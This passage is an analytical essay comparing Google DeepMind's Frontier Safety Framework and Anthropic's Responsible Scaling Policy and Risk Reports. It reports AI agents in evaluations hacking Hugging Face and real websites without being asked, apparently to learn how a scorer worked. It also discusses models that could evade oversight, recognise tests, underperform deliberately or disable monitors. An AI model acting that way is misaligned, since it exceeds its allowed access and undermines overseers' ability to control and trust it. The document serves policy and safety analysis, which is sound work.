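| Cyber uplift | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add the same scale of harm | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, again adding severe harm | Level 2+ |
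| AI research acceleration | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Level 3 |
| AI research automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

The CBRN and cyber definitions mostly restate the harm and leave out the abilities needed to cause it. They don't specify, for example, which laboratory skills make up the minimal set for a biological threat. Google DeepMind has a good reason to keep some of this private, since a list of the hardest steps in an attack would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to the size of the harm, yet Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe", whereas OpenAI does.

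### The CBRN level, from path to safety case

The path begins with people with low to medium resources who want to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Google DeepMind uses what it calls reference scenarios to compare what these people could do with the model's help with what they could do in a world without generative AI.

Before first deploying a new frontier model externally, the company runs "early warning evaluations" of the abilities that matter in those scenarios. Its testers give the model extra tools and computing power to approximate the systems that other people will probably build with it. Later versions of the model need another full assessment only if their added abilities are great enough to undermine the case that the risk is acceptable.

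Because models improve between assessments, Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical Capability Level. Suppose a score of 80 on some test corresponds to the CBRN level, and models gain about 10 points between assessments. An alert at 70 would then be early enough. If progress doubled, a model could go from 69 to 89 between assessments and pass the level before setting off the alert. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small.

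A model that crosses the alert threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan, which usually adds safeguards. If the model is far from the CBRN level, the plan may instead be to update the alert threshold. Once a model reaches the CBRN level, Google DeepMind has to write a safety case, which explains why the safeguards have made the severe risk acceptable in a way that others can assess. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before the model's external deployment.

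The evidence in a safety case can include how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, how widely the company will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what competitors' models can do. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe attack is 1% without generative AI and 3% once a rival has released a capable, weakly protected model. A similar model from Google would still reach the CBRN level, because the baseline for that level excludes generative AI, but Google could argue that releasing it adds almost nothing to the existing 3%. The rival could make the same argument about Google's model, which is the usual weakness of measuring marginal risk.

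| Step | What Google DeepMind publishes in the framework | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Path | The type of attacker | The reference scenarios |
| Threshold | A one-sentence definition | The minimal abilities and the size of a severe harm |
| Alert | Its purpose, and when it may change | The results that trigger it |
| Safeguards | Examples and a recommended security level | Which ones a given model will need |
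| Safety case | The kinds of evidence it may use | How much residual risk is acceptable, and who decides |

The last row matters most, because a weak final decision can waste good work on the earlier steps. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI finds the new risk management process easier to follow but the governance section thin. Google DeepMind does not specify who can block a deployment, what happens when internal teams disagree, when it will consult outside experts, or what information those experts would get.

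Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reported that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would move in September from DeepMind to Google's public policy and government relations division. The move could make them more independent of the researchers who build the models, but it could also bring them closer to colleagues whose job is to defend the company.

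### AI research as a cause of other risks

Google DeepMind's clearest causal claim is that a model's ability to do AI research is a "substantial cross-cutting risk factor" for several pathways to severe harm. Someone who stole a model with this ability could use it to develop other dangerous abilities. A misaligned model could do more damage if it also helped to build its successors. Even without theft or misalignment, AI could advance faster than society can adapt.

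The claim also affects the safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced recommended security levels in version 2.0 to help identify where model weights most needed protection from theft. The levels follow a scale from RAND, a US research organization. Google DeepMind's Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. The two AI research levels call for more security than this, and the automation level calls for the most, even though Google DeepMind expects the extra security to slow innovation.

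These recommendations are the closest Google DeepMind comes to ranking its domains, and it gives reasons for them. CBRN attacks are hard to defend against, but the people a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal its weights. States might want a model that is good at hacking, but automated defenses could limit the damage. Manipulation works more slowly, and society has ways to resist it.

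That is causal reasoning, but it only addresses how much protection against theft is worth its drawbacks. The three misuse domains all end up at Level 2+, so a manager can't use the levels to decide which domain should get the next ten researchers. Google DeepMind can also accept weaker security than recommended if it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

The framework does not add up risks across domains, so a model just short of every level counts as acceptable, as does a model far below all of them. The GovAI researcher suggests that Google DeepMind could do more to assess and communicate the overall risk from its models, and to justify its chosen levels.

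### Misalignment and the new level for stealth

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, treated misalignment as a separate, exploratory domain. The capability levels in that domain were for "illustration only", and the company had no explicit criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

Version 3.1 combines misalignment with AI research. Its change log does not give a reason, but the GovAI researcher presumes that the two risks have similar threat models and need similar safeguards. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) had already given a causal reason for linking them. A model good enough to speed up AI research might act without direction, and a developer would probably use it in its own development process, where it could affect the code and tests that the safety of later models depends on.

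The merged domain also has a lower threshold, called a Tracked Capability Level. Google DeepMind uses these levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe, and so far it has set one for CBRN and one for stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is a model's ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is its ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting. A model reaches this second level when it has enough of both that Google DeepMind cannot rule out it significantly undermining human control. The company then periodically assesses the misalignment risk, including from high-risk internal uses, and adds safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

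The GovAI researcher welcomes Tracked Capability Levels because they start this work before a risk becomes severe. The researcher also considers the stealth level arguably the most important to get right, but criticizes its definition as vague. A strict reading of "cannot rule out" favors caution, because a model stays below the level only if the company has good evidence that it is harmless. But Google DeepMind has not specified which tests would count as ruling out the danger.

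Google DeepMind can also accept a model at the stealth level if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. This is hard to establish because a model with enough situational awareness to recognize a test, and enough stealth to avoid oversight, could behave well while the company measured its tendencies.

The merger also leaves a gap. The framework lists misalignment as a possible cause of severe harm only in the two AI research levels, so a stealthy model that is poor at research but excellent at hacking would never need a safety case about its own behavior. It would need one for cyber misuse, but Google DeepMind defines the cyber domain as models assisting with attacks, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone asking them to.

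### Where safeguards are required

| Level reached | External deployment | High-risk internal deployment | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyber or manipulation | Required | Not required | Not required |
| AI research | Required | Required | Not required |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Required | Required | Not required |

This table covers deployment safeguards, such as monitoring and training a model to refuse. Securing the weights is a separate requirement that also applies during further development, since someone could steal them at any stage.

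The difference between the rows follows from the threat models. An outside criminal cannot misuse a model that only Google's staff can reach, and Google DeepMind thinks background checks and access limits are enough to guard against misuse by employees. A misaligned model can cause harm without anyone misusing it, so internal use can be dangerous from the first day.

Google DeepMind has improved its rule for internal deployments since version 3.0. Flynn and colleagues described extending safety case reviews to "large-scale internal deployments", whereas version 3.1 covers "high-risk" ones, such as using a model to automate AI research or build internal security systems. Risk is the better criterion because a small deployment with access to a sensitive system can do more damage than a large one without that access. OpenAI's 2025 framework still used scale as its criterion.

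Neither company's rule clearly covers what happened in OpenAI's hacking evaluations. Google DeepMind defines an internal deployment as a release to Google employees, so a test of an unreleased prototype may not qualify. Its framework allows safeguards before a model reaches any level, so the company could monitor such tests, but it could also run them without monitoring and still comply.

### From autonomy to harmful manipulation

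| Version | Date | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2024 | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI research |
| 2.0 | February 2025 | Misuse and deceptive alignment |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | CBRN, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, with misalignment exploratory |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, with AI research and misalignment combined |

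Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* presents its four domains as an initial set. The entry for 2.0 is based on AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, which describes the framework's two broad concerns. Deceptive alignment means that a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

Autonomy was no longer a separate domain by November 2025, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed the domains of version 3.0. The change log in version 3.1 gives only dates for the earlier versions and does not explain the removal. Google DeepMind still addresses some of the concern. It notes that securing the weights also guards against a model copying itself out of the company, and the stealth level covers some of what an autonomous model would need to escape control.

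Flynn and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to put into practice its research on how generative AI manipulates people. Their explanation concerns progress in measuring the risk, and they do not argue that manipulation had become more dangerous or that it matters more than autonomy. The EU's list of compulsory risks may also have contributed, although they do not mention it.

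OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework five months earlier, whereas Google DeepMind set a threshold for the most extreme cases and labeled it exploratory. Google DeepMind's choice seems better for a model that could reliably change people's behavior in a crisis, because a company needs to know about that ability before release. But the threshold's usefulness depends on how well the ability can be tested, and Google DeepMind describes research on severe manipulation as nascent.

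### The assessment of Gemini 4 Argon

Google initially withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The following month, it published a long assessment of the model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on threat models for every domain, so Google now explains more of its reasoning in model reports than in the framework. The report has about 30 pages on loss of control, 15 on harmful manipulation, 12 on CBRN and 7 on cybersecurity. Another eight pages cover safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse, with no section on manipulation. Page counts are a crude measure of priorities, but they suggest that Google has put substantial work into measuring manipulation, and more work into safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse than into safeguards against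 manipulation.

The CBRN chapter includes a section on whether the model recognized that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. The cyber and manipulation chapters have no such section, although deliberate underperformance could distort their results too.

Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, which implies that Argon had not reached the acceleration level. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

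Both can be true, because the parts of the work that AI does not speed up limit the pace of the whole process. If AI did a fifth of the work ten times faster and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only about 1.2 times faster. If it did four-fifths of the work ten times faster, the process would be about 3.6 times faster. Automation can therefore spread through a laboratory for some time with little visible effect on its overall pace, and then the pace can rise quickly.

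This is a problem for the acceleration level, which a model reaches only after it has substantially sped up AI progress. Google DeepMind's own research record is good evidence of whether that has happened, because no outsider is likely to try harder to speed up AI research with Google's models. But the framework requires a safety case before high-risk internal deployment of a model at this level, and the model would probably have reached that level through internal use. An early warning would have to come from the alert threshold, and the framework does not specify how much automation would trigger it.

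## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a short list of threats

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has thresholds for only four threats. For each one, it gives the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do, and more ambitious measures the company recommends for the whole industry.

| Threat | Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
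|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use them | Maintain or improve its current "ASL-3" protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop them | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument, but for well-resourced groups |
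| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Models have enough access, trust and ability that catastrophic sabotage is plausible | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies and on its monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Models can replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed | Security research, full records of AI development, alignment tests, better red-teaming and published Risk Reports | A strong argument that covers hostile states, malicious employees and the models themselves |

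AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025. It includes classifiers that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security for model weights. The classifiers have had at least one large gap, which lasted from May 2025 until April 2026 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

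Anthropic changed the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. It had covered significant help with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. It now covers weapons about as damaging as COVID-19 or worse, but only if the model can substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other routes to the same weapon.

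### What "double the rate of progress" means

A model crosses the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also crosses it if Anthropic observes or expects AI to progress at twice its normal rate, automation is plausibly a major cause, and further acceleration is likely.

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as fitting two years of normal progress into one. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate therefore means a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. This requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity.

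Version 3.4 also covers a case in which a hardware shortage would have halved the rate of AI progress, but AI tools restored it to normal. AI would have doubled the rate compared with having no such tools. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because progress might then continue at a steady pace, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The choice fits that purpose, but a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold this way.

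Anthropic's policy used to include an earlier warning level, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but acknowledged that the level was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed it. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks of such a model to acceptable levels.

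That timing looks bad, but Anthropic kept examining the danger. It had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and sabotage became one of the four threats in version 3.0. Anthropic now says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research may be sensible. Such a threshold would be useful. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a blog post on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, notes that the company found accelerating capabilities but not the required doubling.

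### An implicit ranking

Anthropic does not rank the four threats, but it warns that one of them, automated AI research, could alone speed up progress until all the other threats "develop very quickly". In its June 2026 proposals for governments, Anthropic similarly says automated research could accelerate or amplify biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks.

Some of the policy's strictest rules follow from this claim. Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model past the automated research threshold. Its promises to delay development under certain competitive conditions apply only to such models. The industry recommendations for this threat are the most demanding of the four and include controls that even a company's CEO could not get around.

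Anthropic also assesses the harm of sabotage by its effect on other risks. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic reasons that if sabotage made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm of the sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe. This is a criticality calculation, like the one for failed monitoring in the earlier invented example.

Anthropic's firmest promises, however, concern known chemical and biological weapons. It commits to keeping its protections against them at least as strong as they are now, but says it cannot guarantee any level of safety for automated research on its own. Yet Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that helping novices make such weapons is not in the "maximal-stakes category". He is also unsure whether protecting against jailbreaks related to these weapons was worth all the effort.

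Feasibility explains much of the mismatch. Anthropic knows how to build a classifier for questions about pathogens, but nobody knows how to keep a fast-moving AI company secure against the most capable states. Promising only what one can deliver makes sense, as long as the easier work does not displace the more important work.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz makes a different objection to the plan for automated research. He considers its safeguards necessary but thinks they miss the central danger, that capabilities could grow so quickly that existing methods of alignment and control stop working. He is right that nothing in Anthropic's own plan for this threat would slow the research. But he probably underestimates the monitoring and alignment tests, which could catch a misaligned model before it helped train its successors.

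### Why only four threats?

Anthropic argues that it can develop better safeguards by concentrating on a few risks than by spreading itself thin over many. The February Risk Report gives its criteria for choosing them:

- The harm is both large and likely. Anthropic sometimes estimates the expected damage roughly and sometimes reasons informally.
- AI clearly adds to the danger from other technologies.
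- The scenario is plausible in light of history. Attacks that have been rare or mild in the past get lower priority unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that.
- Work on the threat would help with other priority threats, or the threat would give little early warning, so that prevention matters more.

These criteria are closer to a diagnosis than OpenAI's five because they include expected harm and the connections between risks. A risk can also qualify when there is no good test for it, which OpenAI's measurability criterion would not allow. But Anthropic does not publish scores for the threats it considered, so outsiders cannot see how close a rejected threat came to qualifying.

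### Cyberattacks and the Mythos models

Cyberattacks are the most disputed omission. Anthropic's policy never set a formal threshold for them. Earlier versions listed them only as a capability under "active assessment", and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no reason for removing that listing.

As Mowshowitz understands the argument, the policy omits cyberattacks because they are not catastrophic enough on their own. That would fit Anthropic's criteria, since cyberattacks have been common but have rarely killed many people. They also tend to give more warning than a pandemic, because small attacks usually come before large ones.

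It would also explain why Anthropic included cyberattacks in its proposals for governments, where it describes the four chosen risks as severe, difficult to reverse, and plausible in the near term. In those proposals, Anthropic recommends a definition of catastrophe in line with SB 53's, which covers much smaller harms than its own policy does. A large attack on a power grid could easily meet SB 53's definition but not the policy's.

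The weak point in this argument is the phrase "on their own". A model that is good at hacking could help thieves steal model weights, or could break out of its sandbox and disable the monitors meant to catch misalignment. By Anthropic's own criteria, a threat should get extra weight if work on it would help with the others. Mowshowitz finds it odd "even now" to leave cyber out, and thinks Anthropic needs to deal with it in practice.

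Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's own models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, which Anthropic discovered only through a review prompted by the events at OpenAI. The policy's threshold for misaligned AI concerns sabotage that would irreversibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe. It might cover a similar but much worse escape, but a smaller break-in could fall outside the policy.

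Anthropic took precautions with its Mythos models despite the omission, because they are exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic published evidence of the danger, held back general release, and launched Project Glasswing to help secure critical software. Anthropic later released Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but broader classifiers to block misuse. Mythos 5 remained invitation-only.

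OpenAI, which had a written cyber threshold, later restricted Astra's hacking abilities in a similar way. Anthropic had no such threshold, so the Mythos case is some evidence that a company can respond well to a risk missing from its framework, but weaker evidence that it will do so next time. Without a threshold, outsiders could not know in advance what Anthropic would do with such a model, and had no way to object if it did less.

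The gap also affected what Anthropic had to publish. The policy requires a separate risk analysis when the company publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. In a LessWrong discussion of Mythos, commenters disagreed about whether giving the model to a few partners counted as public deployment. One found it awkward that the policy had rules for internal use and general release but none for cases in between.

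Anthropic also tracks cyber misuse outside the policy. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers cyber operations and six other kinds of harm, such as fraud and surveillance. Only one misuse case in the report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs.

### What happened to nuclear and radiological risks

Anthropic also did not explain why version 3.0 dropped nuclear and radiological weapons. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to see these risks as unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The requirement that AI clearly add to the danger may also have counted against including them, since a chatbot cannot supply fissile material.

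These are guesses, and Anthropic could easily replace them with its actual reasons. Mowshowitz proposes that each Risk Report include a section called "Risks Not Considered", which would cover any danger that another major laboratory tracks. He thinks a sentence or two would sometimes be enough. The policy would stay short, and readers could tell a deliberate omission from an oversight, which is one of the main benefits of a catalogue.

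### From fixed safety levels to written arguments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. From 2023 until early 2026, Anthropic organized the policy around AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed the safeguards of the next level.

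Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly blank, expecting to fill them in later. Version 3.0 of the policy kept the levels as names for existing protections and stopped using them for future ones. A developer whose model crosses a future threshold should instead make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control.

The old system assumed that Anthropic could tell when a model had crossed a threshold. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

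Karnofsky adds that the old rules distorted the company's judgment. If Anthropic had declared that a model needed level 4 protections, it might have had to pause for years, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the threshold. He felt this pressure himself, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

Karnofsky also gives an example of how a fixed commitment can lead a company to set the wrong priorities. To meet the level 3 security standard, Anthropic put much of its effort into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which make large model-weight files harder to steal. He considers that a reasonable bet but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, "unsexy" improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

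A company can adapt a written argument to new evidence in a way that it cannot adapt a list of controls, but a written argument also gives it more room to persuade itself. Anthropic's CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. Mowshowitz objects that a company can always convince itself if the release is important enough. He would trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI even less with the same freedom.

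Anthropic has added some outside checks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. The trust and the board must both approve any report that relies heavily on marginal risk. But a critical review would not by itself block a release.

### The argument over the abandoned pause

The most controversial change in version 3.0 removed the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic defends this by arguing that AI risk is a collective action problem. If one careful company stopped while others continued, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry,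 which it says it cannot follow alone.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delaying a model that has passed the automated research threshold in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not matched. Neither commitment applies if even one careless competitor is level with Anthropic, which Mowshowitz considers the most likely scenario. Anthropic could still pause in that situation, and says it would strongly consider pausing even where the policy does not require it.

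Critics also accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. In the LessWrong comments on Karnofsky's post, one person recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another argues that people based career decisions on the promise to pause.

The written commitment was weaker than that. Williams and Freund point out that the first version had an escape clause for an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its promise was firmer. The critics therefore have a better case about how Anthropic presented the policy than about what the text required.

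Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They agree that the collective action problem is real, and they already doubted that Anthropic would have paused. They think openly admitting this is better than retaining a promise the company would not honor, or using the escape clause and then having a reason to understate the risk. They also stress that Anthropic weakened future commitments rather than safeguards already in place. For example, protecting model weights against theft by states is now only an industry recommendation.

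They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reporting. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Three months later, Anthropic published its proposals for governments, including options for blocking the deployment of dangerous models. Mowshowitz was skeptical of the Risk Reports at first but now says he was wrong, because they reveal so much that Anthropic could have kept private.

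### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's main replacement for the old requirements is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic hopes publishing them will get busy departments to cooperate on work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. Karnofsky says the company looked for ambitious but achievable goals, and asked whether some other use of the same resources would reduce risk more.

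| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" research into unusually strong security | Met by April 2, 2026 |
| Report on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards | Met on March 29, 2026 |
| Consider a further public goal on data retention | Decided against one in May, though Anthropic began a major project on the subject |
| Finish the first phase of the moonshot research by May 15, 2026 | Postponed on May 5 to September 30 |
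| Publish policy proposals by July 1, 2026 | Apparently met by the June proposals for governments |

The postponement is the clearest example of prioritization in Anthropic's documents. The company moved resources from the moonshot research to a broad program of smaller security improvements because it expected the program to do more for safety. It had also become skeptical that isolated computer networks, one of the moonshot ideas, would be feasible within a year or two. Karnofsky had feared that Anthropic was neglecting the smaller improvements.

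But Anthropic announced the change only ten days before the deadline. It has promised to avoid weakening goals simply because it cannot meet them, but outsiders cannot tell whether the research was on schedule when it moved the resources. The public roadmap also doesn't include budgets or staff numbers. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its goals, which would make such changes easier to judge.

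The roadmap also reflects the causal importance Anthropic gives to automated research, since most of its goals reappear in the company's plan for that threat. One of these goals, automating investigations of misuse, even covers cyberattacks, because Anthropic will start with suspected hacking.

Anthropic's target dates leave little margin, because it thinks its models could automate or dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027. It aims to have better red-teaming, automated investigations and comprehensive records of its AI development by January 1 of that year. Its target for the broad security program, which it considered important enough to delay the moonshot research, is July 1, 2027.

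## Anthropic's Risk Reports: breaking one risk into its causes

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires Risk Reports, in which the company assesses how serious each of its four threats currently is. The system card that Anthropic publishes with each new model mainly describes what that model can do, whereas a Risk Report covers all of the company's models, including those only its staff can use, and the safeguards around them.

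For each threat, Anthropic assesses both the risk it adds to what other developers already pose and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. A company cannot make this second risk look smaller by pointing to careless competitors, which is the usual weakness of measuring marginal risk.

### From the 2025 pilot to August 2026

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the policy might impose later. They assessed only the threat that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) had determined that Claude Opus 4 was below the policy's threshold for automating AI research, so no decision under the policy depended on the result.

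METR reviewed the pilot and agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory do a significant amount of misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without Anthropic's evaluations making this obvious. METR still thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. What a model could do unnoticed has become a more important question in each later report.

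When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It did so because its assessments of automated research had become more subjective than it liked. It published a report on Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026. Anthropic redacted parts of the public version but planned to show them to some outside reviewers. METR (2026) reviewed the report twice because Anthropic sent a revised version on March 3.

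The first full Risk Report, covering all four threats, also came out in February. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Mythos Preview, and the second full Risk Report followed on August 14.

| Date | Main models | Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
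| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

These verbal ratings can stay the same even when the risk changes, much like the likelihood bands in the UK's risk register. Anthropic thought the risk had risen by April, and warned that it would need to work faster on safeguards to keep risks low, but the rating was still "very low". The June rating comes from a system card whose summary originally gave the risk as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match the rest of the document, then raised the rating to "low" seven weeks later.

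Anthropic also changed its definition of the threat. In February, it counted harm from "more innocent mistakes" by a model in a high-stakes setting. According to Mowshowitz, the August version excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. He considers this an error because much of the damage in OpenAI's incidents was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. The rating rose even though Anthropic was counting fewer kinds of harm.

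### How Anthropic divides the risk from misalignment

The August misalignment assessment focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company describing Model 2 as one of many exploratory models it never intended to release.

Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from these models' misaligned behavior after safeguards have done their work. It divides this total into three parts:

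Total risk = natural misalignment through eight covered pathways + natural misalignment through other pathways + deliberately engineered misalignment

Natural misalignment arises without anyone intending it. A person or an AI system causes engineered misalignment on purpose, for example by tampering with training data. The eight pathways are ways a model could abuse its access inside a powerful organization, such as an AI developer or a government.

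Anthropic then divides the covered part by what it knows about the misalignment and how widely it appears. Known misalignment is any form that the company has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, which means that it affects a wide range of situations and would probably show up in training or testing. It can also be context-dependent, which means that it appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic breaks each of the three terms into the same factors:

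Risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that goes unmitigated

Suppose a form of misalignment has a 2% chance of existing and would cause 1,000 units of harm without safeguards, which would prevent 90% of it. It adds 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.10, or 2 units, to the total expected harm. Anthropic makes its own argument in words, as a numbered series of claims.

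| Misalignment through the covered pathways | Likelihood and harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that Anthropic's threat modeling is sufficient, so other pathways add little risk. Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low.

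Mowshowitz calls the breakdown an "accounting identity", true by definition but not obviously useful because nobody knows how to measure the factors. He is right that the formula is not evidence that the risk is low, but it is still useful because a critic can dispute one factor and see how much the total depends on it.

His objection to Claim 6 is a good example. If pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic doesn't know about it, the company's tests have already failed, so its safeguards would probably fail too. That is convincing, but if the unmitigated share were 90% rather than 30%, the risk from pervasive misalignment would triple and still be small, provided such misalignment is as unlikely as Anthropic thinks. An error in Claim 3 could matter much more, because a probability that Anthropic puts at one in 10,000 could be one in 100.

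Mowshowitz also rejects Claim 7. Dealing with eight anticipated pathways is only weak evidence about pathways that nobody anticipated. A fairer test would be how well existing safeguards handle problems their designers had not considered. OpenAI's agents provided something like that test when they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. The damage was far from catastrophic, but the agents' motive looked little like the deliberate sabotage that most of the eight pathways describe.

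He doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind. A model that misbehaves in one situation out of a million could still cause a catastrophe if that is the situation where it has the most power.

### Several claims rest on one premise

Claim 1 is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. It supports many of the factors in the formula but is not one itself. If models cannot hide misbehavior well, the absence of severe misbehavior in tests and past use is good evidence that they are not severely misaligned. Monitors would also probably catch a misaligned model before it did much damage. If Claim 1 is false, both arguments become much weaker, and Anthropic acknowledges in the August report that many of its other claims would then fail.

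An invented example shows why this matters for the arithmetic. Suppose the premise has a 90% chance of being true.

| | Premise true (90%) | Premise false (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of hidden misalignment | 0.5% | 10% | 1.45% |
| Chance that it goes unmitigated | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Chance of both | 0.05% | 9% | 0.95% |

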